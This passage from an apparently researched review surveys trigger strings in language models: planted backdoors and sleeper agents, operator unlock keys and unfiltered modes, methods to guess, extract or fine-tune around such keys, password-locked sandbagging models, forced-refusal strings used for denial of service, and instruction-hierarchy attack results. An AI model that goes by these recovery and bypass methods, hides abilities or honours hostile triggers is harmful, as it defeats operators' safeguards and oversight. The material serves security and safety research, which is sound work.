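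Li and colleagues report that the models showed the intended behaviour 97% of the time on average with the trigger and less than 2% of the time without it. The weakest result was for medical access on Gemma-2-9B, where the trigger worked 82% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 10 to 20 examples with the trigger were enough for nearly perfect activation in all four tasks.

Several triggers in one model can interfere. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B handled all four with little loss, but on Gemma-2-9B the medical trigger became much less reliable when the model also had the other three. An operator therefore can't assume that triggers that pass separate tests will work together.

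Later fine-tuning can also weaken a trigger. The triggers mostly survived further training on general instructions, but training on computer code weakened some of them, and in some models the safety trigger was among the more fragile. Li and colleagues note that the triggers faded without causing erratic behaviour. This is fairly safe for a trigger that unlocks medical answers, because the model goes back to giving general information and a referral. But when a safety trigger fades, the model answers harmful requests while the operator believes the protection is on.

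The model's behaviour without the safety trigger therefore matters. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras. The model refuses with the trigger and complies without it. If the untriggered tests used similar requests, as this example suggests, the near-zero activation rate means that the models refused almost no harmful requests by default. The trigger would then be precise, but the operator would have lost the model's ordinary refusals. By contrast, BackdoorAlign's model still refused about three-quarters of harmful questions without the prompt.

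### Triggers that loosen by design

The medical trigger makes the model more permissive. By default, the model responds that it can't give personal medical advice, but when the trigger is present, it responds that access is granted and answers. Anyone who can get the trigger into the right place has the same access as an authorised user, because the trigger is the only check.

Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the model's owner controls the triggers and that users cannot see them. But elsewhere in the paper, they describe good triggers as transparent and meaningful, and say users can include them in normal interactions. A readable trigger is suitable for changing the model's style, where misuse does little harm. For access control, the operator needs the trigger to stay secret, and a readable one is easier to guess.

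Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, went further and trained a fully unfiltered mode into a model. Three random eight-character strings each switch Qwen3-8B to a different mode, in which it gives safe and helpful answers, gives unfiltered answers, or refuses. The unfiltered mode is for a company's own safety testers. Putting all three modes in one model saves the company from training and running several.

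The strings worked well. With the same weights and the same 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, changing only the string raised the share of unsafe replies from 0% in the helpful mode to 87% in the unfiltered mode.

The model was also harder to jailbreak than the original Qwen3-8B. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts, it scored 95.5 out of 100 for safety in the helpful mode, compared with 69 for the original. In the refusing mode, essentially no replies were unsafe. An operator might reasonably accept a hidden unfiltered mode in return for better protection against ordinary attacks. But the prompts came from a fixed collection, and nobody had written them to exploit the strings.

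Si and colleagues say that the server adds the strings out of users' sight, which prevents users from switching on the unfiltered mode. They tested wrong and missing strings on a version of the model that also followed separate American and Chinese safety policies. Its average score on English tests fell from 97.5 with the correct string to 90.8 with random strings and 94 with no system prompt, so a wrong string did not generally unlock the unfiltered mode. They leave preventing misuse of that mode to future work.

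Other designs have no mode that loosens the model's restrictions. *MOSAIC* (2026) trains control tokens that make a model refuse chosen categories of request, while the model's weights stay frozen. Removing a token restores the original model. The main risk is that the model may learn to refuse harmless requests just because a token is present. To counter this, the training pushes the model's answers to harmless requests towards the answers it would give without the token.

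### The same method used for attacks

Before BackdoorAlign, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that an attacker could plant a trigger that switches off a model's refusals. The attacker tampers with the human ratings that a developer uses for safety training. A single trigger word then makes the model answer harmful requests of any kind, including requests that were not in the tampered data. This backdoor proved harder to plant than earlier ones with narrower effects.

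In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully in most situations but harmfully when given a cue, such as a particular year. According to Si and colleagues' summary, later safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks may have taught the models to hide it better. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported that a new backdoor withstood all seven defences they tried, while five older ones either had limited success or did not withstand the defences.

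An operator that plants no trigger of its own can still face this threat if it builds its assistant on someone else's model, which may contain a trigger the operator doesn't know about. Li and colleagues' results suggest that routine fine-tuning will often leave such a trigger working.

### Phrases that resemble the trigger

The formula in *Backdoor4Good* treats activation as a yes-or-no check, but in the experiments no separate program performed that check. The models learned from examples when to change their behaviour, so they could have learned a looser rule than the operator intended. Testing a model with and without the trigger doesn't show how it responds to input that resembles the trigger.

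Research on inoculation prompting, a different training method, suggests that similar phrases can be a problem. Developers who have to train on flawed data, such as insecure code, add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, then leave it out when people use the model. They want the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

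In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction included in training becomes a trigger for the trained behaviour, and that other phrases can set off the same behaviour. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained model gave its name as Hitler nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without it.

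The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought out the persona at a substantial rate. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying did too, though the rate ranged from zero to 90% across training runs. When Dubiński and colleagues trained with a differently worded instruction, only phrases very close to it brought out the persona. The wording of a trigger can affect how precisely a model learns it, and one successful training run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

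A trigger can also form by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether an invented word is a safer trigger, since it has no similar phrases in ordinary language. They added a new token to a model with 120 billion weights and trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in a "quarantine" context marked by the token. They then trained it to give risky advice with the token present, and tested it without the token. The first row below shows results with a plain system prompt, and the others show results with prompts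 describing the assistant as being in a certain mode.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contained the token, but the word "quarantine" still raised the rate of risky advice to about the level (49%) of a model that had not read the documents. Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts had produced almost no bad behaviour, so the words alone were not the cause. The documents had associated the token with quarantine, and the training prompts had placed it in sentences much like the test prompts, so other words could act as substitutes for it.

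These triggers differ from an operator's switch in that nobody had trained the models to ignore similar phrases, and the bad behaviour was a side effect that the developers wanted to suppress. A random string with no explanation attached may leak less, as Si and colleagues' test with wrong strings suggests. An operator could also train the model to behave normally on near misses. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a related repair, which trains inoculated models to give their normal answers even when the original instruction is present.

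### Where a trigger acts inside the model

If a trigger had its own part of the model, an operator might be able to lock, inspect or remove that part without affecting anything else. Two studies from 2026 looked for such a part in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words, that switch the model's output from English to French or German.

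Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared two sets of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. One set contained the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger's effect. The other contained the ten that mattered most when the text was already in French or German and the model continued in that language. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

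Jaccard index = heads in both sets ÷ heads in either set

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes, so the two sets had three to six heads in common. Chance would give an index below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. Disabling them had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French.

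*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model and finds a more complicated path. Early layers combine the three words into one signal. In many of the middle layers, a classifier trained to recognise French still classifies the model's internal state as English, so a search for French there would miss the trigger. The last layer then turns the signal into French words, using the same component that handles ordinary French.

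The model had also learned a looser trigger than the one its developers trained into it. The three words worked 98.9% of the time in the original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% of the time when fully reversed. Shuffling the pieces within the words mostly stopped the trigger from working.

Both studies suggest that a trigger activates abilities the model already has, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) interprets them the same way. If safety triggers also work like this, a trigger that switches on refusals would rely on the same internal mechanisms that jailbreaks and steering vectors can suppress. It would strengthen the model's existing refusals without adding an independent safeguard. A hostile trigger would also be difficult to remove, because disabling the parts of the model it uses could damage normal behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the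 French trigger by corrupting the signal at a single position in the text, but this sometimes produced nonsense.

However, switching languages is very different from switching off refusals, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components or need their own.

### Whether intent and governance separate the two uses

Li and colleagues argue that intent and governance determine whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature. They are right that the training method is neutral. Both BackdoorAlign, which makes customers safer, and Rando and Tramèr's attack teach a model to connect a string with a way of responding to harmful requests.

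Governance also matters in practice because an operator that knows its own trigger can test it, watch for its use and train it away if it leaks. A company that inherits an attacker's trigger must find it before it can do any of this. Li and colleagues call for tools that list the triggers in a model and check them against the operator's declared policies, which would help with both kinds of trigger.

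But the argument leaves out what the trigger does. BackdoorAlign's secret prompt is fairly safe for anyone to have once the model is running, because it only adds refusals. The string that turns on Si and colleagues' unfiltered mode is dangerous if an outsider gets it. The company's good intentions affect how carefully it guards the string, but the model responds the same way to anyone who uses it. After a leak, the string does the same job as Rando and Tramèr's trigger word.

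Operators and attackers want some of the same properties in a trigger. Li and colleagues suggest making useful triggers harder to remove accidentally through later fine-tuning, while still letting the owner remove them deliberately. A trigger that loosens safeguards, if built this way, would also be more likely to survive fine-tuning by a downstream company that might not know it was there.

### What the operator adds

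A trigger that loosens a model's safety behavior gives attackers a new way in, unlike a steering image on a service that already accepts pictures. The added risk can be large even if outsiders could jailbreak the model in other ways. A jailbreak often takes many attempts and may work on only some requests, while Si and colleagues' unfiltered string is eight characters long and worked on most of the HarmBench requests.

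A trigger phrase is also easier to share than an optimised image. Anyone can copy it into a message, and it may work on services that accept only text. It has no effect on unrelated models, but it can still work on models fine-tuned from the same weights.

The operator can avoid most of this exposure by choosing which behavior to train. A trigger that only adds refusals gives outsiders little to exploit, provided the model is reasonably safe without it. An operator that needs an unfiltered model for internal testing can keep a separate one on its own machines. This takes more resources than Si and colleagues' combined model, but it leaves no unfiltered mode in the public model for outsiders to unlock. If the operator puts a loosening trigger in the public model, the model's safety depends on outsiders being unable to learn the string or unable to place it where the model will act on it.

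## Guessing, recovering or bypassing a secret key in the prompt

A trigger that loosens a model's refusals can serve as a key if the operator gives it only to people entitled to the looser behaviour. For instance, a hospital could give its doctors a secret string, and the model would answer questions about prescription drugs only when a request contains it. Outsiders can guess the key, recover it from the model, or bypass it by getting the locked behaviour without it. A long random key prevents guessing and makes some recovery methods less effective, but it doesn't prevent a bypass.

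### Guessing the key

In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights to unlock certain knowledge when given a key. The key was a string of ten random tokens that authorised users put in the system prompt. In one experiment it unlocked medical answers, and in another it unlocked facts the researchers had first taught the models about invented authors. With the key, the models answered these questions about as well as models trained on the same material without a lock.

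The guessing test used ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). The models refused every restricted question, and Liu and colleagues conclude that only the exact key works. The test doesn't quite establish this, because a random guess is very unlikely to have even one correct token in the right place, so the result doesn't show how the models respond to a nearly correct key.

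Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *IDENTITY LOCK* that wrong guesses close to the secret key can matter a great deal. They considered a company whose model runs on another firm's servers, where anyone who steals the company's access credentials can use it. They trained models to answer only requests that begin with a wake word and to reply "Sorry, I don't know" to the rest. They then tried other words on two locked models, one with an ordinary wake word and one with an invented name.

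| Correct key | Word tried instead | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100% |
| Vivid | Bright | 99.81% |
| Vivid | Lively | 99.81% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33.09% |
| Vivid | Echo | 17.29% |
| Vivid | Random characters | 3.53% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.81% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.19% |
| SylphicMind | SpiritConsciousness | 0.19% |
| SylphicMind | Spark, Echo or random characters | 0% |

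All three synonyms of "Vivid" unlocked the model almost completely, and even unrelated words had some effect. The invented name was harder to bypass, although "EtherealMind" worked. That word has the same ending as the key, so the model may have learned to respond to "Mind" alone, but one example isn't enough to tell. The examples that taught the models to refuse contained no wake word at all, so the models never had to distinguish the right word from a similar one, which may explain why other words also worked.

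Planted backdoors can also respond to words other than the trained trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that such words produced harmful answers.

A short calculation shows how much harder a random string is to guess. Suppose an outsider can make ten guesses a second, and that the dictionary has 50,000 words and the model's vocabulary 50,000 tokens. If k of N possible keys work, someone who tries them in random order needs on average

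(N + 1) / (k + 1)

guesses to find one.

| Key | Possible keys | Average guesses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary word | 50,000 | 25,000 | 42 minutes |
| One dictionary word, with three synonyms that also work | 50,000 | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| Eight random letters and digits | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 350,000 years |
| Ten random tokens | 9.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.5 × 10³⁸ years |

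Even if a model accepted any key with five of its ten tokens right, an outsider would need about 10²¹ guesses, which would take 4 trillion years. But if the model answered slightly more often as the guesses got closer, an outsider could work out the key one token at a time. That would take at most 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 guesses, or about 14 hours. The results for "Vivid" show that a wrong key can have a partial effect, and Liu and colleagues' test does not rule out partial effects for random keys.

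The operator of a hosted service has a good chance of noticing attempts to guess the key because, as Su and colleagues point out, a long run of refusals is easy to detect. Someone with a downloaded copy of the model can keep guessing without the operator seeing the attempts.

### Recovering the key from the model

Security researchers have developed several ways to find planted triggers, mainly so that developers can check models they did not train. Operators train a model to respond to a key much as attackers train one to respond to a backdoor trigger, so these methods might also find a key.

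In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) presented SODA, a method for reconstructing a model's input from its output. SODA starts with an equal mixture of all vocabulary tokens at each input position. It uses gradients to adjust the mixtures until the model's output matches the observed one, then picks the token with the largest share at each position. The method requires the model's weights.

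The table shows how often SODA recovered a string of random tokens exactly. For each string, SODA had the probability the model gave to every possible next token.

| Model | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million weights | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 100% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
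| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.9% | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

This method would find most keys of up to three tokens but would usually miss a key of ten. But these are small models, and a longer search would probably recover more of the long strings.

To recover a key with SODA, an outsider would also need the model's response to a request that contained the key, preferably with the token probabilities. On the smallest model, SODA recovered 79.5% of hidden inputs of one to ten tokens from the probabilities for a single output token, but only 3.6% from 25 tokens of plain text. A method that works without the model's weights recovered 0.5% from plain text.

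Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on a public test model with planted triggers and recovered six of them exactly. The method can therefore find strings trained into a model as well as arbitrary inputs.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's weights and 50 ordinary examples, without any output from a triggered request. The method builds a phrase one token at a time, looking for tokens that push the model towards a particular answer. It penalises words that would do so anyway, such as "delicious" in a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

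The tests used ten versions of Qwen3-4B for each trigger and each way of planting it. The method found the one-token trigger "mb" every time. For the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously", it recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens across the ten models with one way of planting the trigger and all 30 with the other. The search is slow, taking about 23 hours on one GPU for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

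These models only chose from a fixed list of one-token answers. Finding a ten-token key in a model that writes freely would be much harder. A search that adds one token at a time also works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own, which may not be true of a random key.

The search missed one trigger, "fabulous magnificent", in all ten of the review-classifying models where the researchers planted it. But this trigger was easier to guess, because other words of praise, such as "excellent", also triggered these models. Their median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models trained on "Tell me seriously".

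Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to get a model to reproduce memorised training examples, then looks for strings that recur in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six models in an insecure-code experiment. Making a key longer may not help much against this method, because the key appears in every training example that it unlocks and the model may memorise it whole. However, when Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

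Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method to look for kinds of prompt that make a model behave unusually. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model learns the suspect model's everyday behaviour, but not a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. If the two models' activations still differ sharply on another prompt, that prompt may be close to a trigger.

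One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise also stood out clearly. Neither kind of prompt activates the trigger, but together they come close to describing it.

The researchers then trained versions of this model to evade the method. The Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place, but the trigger now worked less than half the time.

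This approach suits triggers that have a meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect it to find an arbitrary memorised string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. They tested a Gemma-2 model that performed badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The method singled out multiple-choice questions but could not have revealed the password. Someone who knows which ability a model hides and can retrain the model may not need the password.

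### Getting the locked behaviour without the key

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model does not normally show. They trained models to answer well when given a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the models without the password.

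Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Examples from one subject also unlocked others, sometimes even ones locked with a different password.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgement of whether each answer is right, not examples of good answers. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few right answers to reward.

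Locking models from the start of training helped only a little. Small models with 18 million weights that were locked throughout training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

A longer password doesn't protect against fine-tuning, which changes how the model behaves when the password is absent. Greenblatt and colleagues' models gave poor answers that concealed their abilities, rather than refusing, but Wang and colleagues' BackdoorAlign experiments showed that refusals are also easy to train away.

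Someone with the weights can also change the activations directly. *LLM Forensics* studied models with a language-switching trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into many features. Some of these features could make a model continue an English text in French or German without the trigger. The features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so finding where a model recognises a key may not be enough to unlock it.

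Most outsiders can only send prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are poorly suited to testing jailbreaks because they made no special effort to make the models resist them. Later studies of keys provide some evidence about prompts, since they measured how locked models respond to requests without the key.

Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that their lock sometimes failed this way. Their test on invented authors had 4,000 questions the model should answer and 400 it should refuse because the key was missing. Llama-2-7B answered 97.43% of the first group, or 3,897 questions. These made up 98.26% of all its answers, so it must also have answered about 69 of the 400 restricted questions, or 17%. The same calculation gives 11% for Llama-3-8B and 1% for Llama-2-13B. In the medical experiment, the rate was below 1% for all three models.

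These leaks are hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' report that the models refused every restricted question in the guessing test. Perhaps a string of random tokens before a question makes a model more likely to refuse.

In most of Su and colleagues' tests, locked models answered fewer than 5% of questions when the wake word was missing. But GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model they tested, answered 19% of questions from a set of medical dialogues.

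Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *DON'T INOCULATE EVERYTHING*, tried to make a model behave badly only when the prompt contained a password. They built on inoculation prompting, using an instruction that asked for the bad behaviour only if the password, the token "dziew", was present. Other training examples showed normal behaviour when the password was wrong or missing.

They did this with six models, each with a different unwanted behaviour. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for four of them. For capital letters, the score is the percentage of letters in capitals. For the other behaviours, it is an AI judge's average rating, so a score of 30 doesn't mean 30% of the replies were bad.

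| Prompt | Sycophancy | All capitals | Poetic style | Dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with the correct password | 75.1 | 87.2 | 70.2 | 97.1 |
| Instruction with the most effective wrong or altered password | 39.6 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 31.2 |
| Instruction without a password | 22.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 31.7 |
| Ordinary prompt with the correct password | 45.7 | 2.9 | 29.9 | 55.3 |

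The password had a large effect on every behaviour but did not fully contain them. Without it, the six models' scores ranged from about 7 to 32. The low end is unimportant, since a few per cent of letters in ordinary text are capitals anyway. But a score of 31.7 for dangerous medical advice would matter a good deal to an operator who believed the password locked that behaviour.

Wrong passwords generally had little more effect than no password, which suggests that training on them helped. The main exception was the correct password in square brackets, which raised sycophancy to 39.6, though that result was very uncertain. The researchers chose "dziew" because it gave the clearest separation in preliminary tests, so another password might leak more.

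Dymkiewicz and colleagues neither searched for prompts that would defeat the lock nor ran systematic jailbreaks. Liu and Su and their colleagues tested wrong and missing keys but not jailbreaks. The rates without a key therefore show what an outsider gets just by asking, and someone who tries harder would probably get more.

### Hosted models and open weights

Outsiders are unlikely to find a long random key on a hosted service by themselves, because there are too many possibilities to guess and the effective recovery methods require the weights. The operator can make recovery even harder by returning only text, without the probabilities. The second premise, that outsiders can find an input that works, therefore looks weak for the key itself. It is much stronger if the key is an ordinary word, because a synonym may be enough.

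The operator still has to trust everyone who holds the key. Liu and colleagues warn that a leak would let others misuse the restricted information. Their key is fixed during training, so replacing it requires retraining the model. Skapars and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered hidden system prompts from a service's replies. If the operator's software adds the key to the prompt without showing it to the user, an authorised user might still be able to extract it and pass it on.

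It is less certain whether outsiders can reach the locked behaviour on a hosted service without the key. If customers can fine-tune the locked model, a few examples may be enough. If they can only send prompts, the studies found some leakage even without an attack, but did not measure how much more a determined attacker could get. When the key switches off ordinary refusals, a jailbreak that gets past them would probably also have worked on a model that had no key. In that case, adding a key leaves the operator no worse off, provided it stays secret.

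For an open-weight model, the second premise holds in practice. Attackers may fail to recover a long random key, but anyone who can fine-tune the model has little need for it. If the key only switches off refusals, it adds little to what outsiders can already do, since they can cheaply remove refusals themselves. A key meant to keep knowledge or abilities from the public is unreliable, and the developer would do better to leave them out of the published model.

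## Whether a model can tell who sent an instruction

Anthropic published a test string for developers that, like a secret key, worked for anyone who had it. In 2025, its documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* explained that the Claude service can stop a reply partway through and return a refusal code with no message for the user. The page included the string, which triggered this refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled it without writing a prohibited request.

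The string also worked when it appeared in someone else's text. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a blog, hoping to reduce AI-written spam. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat app paused the conversation.

The reaction almost certainly came from a filter around the model, although Anthropic did not say so outright. Its documentation describes three kinds of refusal. Classifiers, separate programs that look for policy violations while the model writes, stop the reply with a refusal code. Invalid input gets an error code. When the model itself refuses, it writes an ordinary text reply. The test string produced the classifiers' code, and the notice Aphyr saw attributed the refusal to "safety filters".

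One occurrence of the string could block a whole conversation, because chat software usually resends earlier messages with each new request and the filter would detect the string again. Anthropic told developers that refusals would continue until they removed the refused turn.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, but cites no announcement. A later version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer includes the string.

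The refusal string was still causing trouble shortly before then. A Wikipedia editor had placed it on the talk page of an AI agent, built on Claude, that was writing articles against the site's rules. In March, the agent reported in *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) that every scheduled run that fetched the page stopped. Finding the cause took twelve hours because there was no error message. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* also reports that the string worked, while Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that it did not. Both could be right about different times, since the agent's operator later changed the software to replace the string before the model read it.

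The blogger and the editor had understandable reasons, but the same trick could help someone avoid scrutiny. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* considers an organisation that uses Claude to assess documents or source code. Anyone who hid the string in a document could end the assessment before the checks ran, and the record could look like a normal completion. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* similarly warns that refusals in general arrive as successful responses, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss them.

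Anthropic now recommends retrying refused requests on another model. An operator that does this should test the second model as carefully as the first, because an outsider who can force a refusal can then influence which model answers.

The string could only make Claude refuse, so the first premise was wrong to say that the channel can loosen safeguards. Outsiders could still use the string for denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable without breaking into it. The filter did not check where the string came from, so it treated a stranger's web page like a developer's test. A test setting tied to the developer's account would have avoided this flaw.

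### Forced refusals without a special string

Removing the string did not end the problem, because other text can also provoke refusals. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had described the general attack two years earlier. It used safeguards' false alarms to block legitimate requests, either with specially made prompts or by tampering with fine-tuning data.

Malware authors have since tried something similar. *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on the security company ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contains a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon, in a comment that has no effect when the script runs. ESET's researchers think the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

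Schneier (2026) discusses a similar case in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* and notes that ordinary detection methods still work on such files. The trick mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model to examine files first.

It also fails more often than it succeeds. Fetterman (2026), of the security group Cisco Talos, examined text aimed at AI analysis in 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026 in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers every kind of text aimed at AI tools, including false claims that a file is harmless, so the rate for forced refusals alone may differ.

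A scanner should refuse if its own user asks for help with a nuclear weapon. If the same request appears in a file the user wants checked, the scanner should keep scanning and treat the request as evidence. The words are the same in both cases, so the scanner has to distinguish the cases by where the words came from.

### Ranking messages by role

The usual remedy is to label each message with a role and train the model to rank the roles. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this ranking in 2024 and called it the instruction hierarchy. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the original version put system messages from the model's provider first, then the user's messages, then tool output, which includes web pages and search results. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

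Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, define the ranking as a series of restrictions on the reply. The model starts with every possible reply and works down from the highest role:

replies still allowed = replies allowed so far ∩ replies this role accepts

The symbol ∩ means the replies found in both groups. If there are none, the model ignores the lower role's instruction and keeps the replies it had.

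Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer asks for answers in French, and the user asks for the PIN. The system message rules out every reply containing the PIN, and the developer's message rules out any that aren't in French. None of the remaining replies gives the user the PIN, so the model declines in French.

Under this rule, a user can make the assistant stricter than the operator requires but cannot lift the operator's restrictions. An instruction to refuse that appears in a web page also has no effect, because it conflicts with the user's request.

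The formula leaves a gap because it lets through instructions that create no conflict. For example, a web page might tell the model to add an advertisement to its summary, which the model could do while still giving the user the summary. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which tool output supplies information and has no authority to give new instructions unless a higher role grants it.

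### How reliably current models respect roles

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between roles, running each test five times. In some tests, the user asked for something the system prompt prohibited. In others, a tool returned text containing the conflicting instruction. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

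| Model | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When no instructions conflicted, the models passed 96.6% of the system-prompt tests and 98.3% of the tool tests, so most failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. An operator should test both kinds of conflict because a model can handle them differently. Grok 4.20 usually followed the system prompt when a user challenged it, but followed text from tools in more than a third of the tests.

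One group of tool tests included instructions meant to make the models refuse, change the task or skip a required step, and the models resisted 66.6% of these on average.

The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. With a plain rule, the models followed the system prompt 78.3% of the time when directly asked to break the rule. Adding text that told them to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. Warnings about tool output helped some models far more than others. With a detailed warning, Grok 4.20's score on the tool tests rose from 31% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite's rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

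These scores may overstate how well models resist determined attackers, because the conflicting instructions came from fixed templates that nobody adapted to a particular model. Most of the instructions were also harmless, so the benchmark is a good test of whether models prioritize instructions by rank but a weaker test of their safeguards.

Some models do not seem to have learned the ranking at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by role. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and its internal activations indicated which instruction it would follow. Steering those activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53%, though the test covered only four conflicts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference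 Time* (2026) similarly reports that models can give the user's request too much weight internally.

### Training a model against attacks on the ranking

Guo and colleagues show that training can improve a model's ability to tell who sent an instruction. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a short program could check, such as never printing a certain word. A second model attacked it throughout training, revising its messages as GPT-5-Mini improved.

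Across 16 tests, the share of conflicts that the model handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Safety policies in the system prompt also became more effective, with unsafe replies falling from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The lack of improvement there would matter to a provider that relies on system messages to limit what operators can do.

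The researchers also hired 127 people to attack the models, usually offering a $510 bounty for success against each combination of model and rule. The attackers could keep refining their messages.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

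The monitor is the same model, used a second time to check whether a reply breaks the ranking. Each attempt succeeded only 1.5% of the time, but attackers who could try about 33 times broke more than a third of the tasks. Training cut that by two-thirds. When Guo and colleagues then trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

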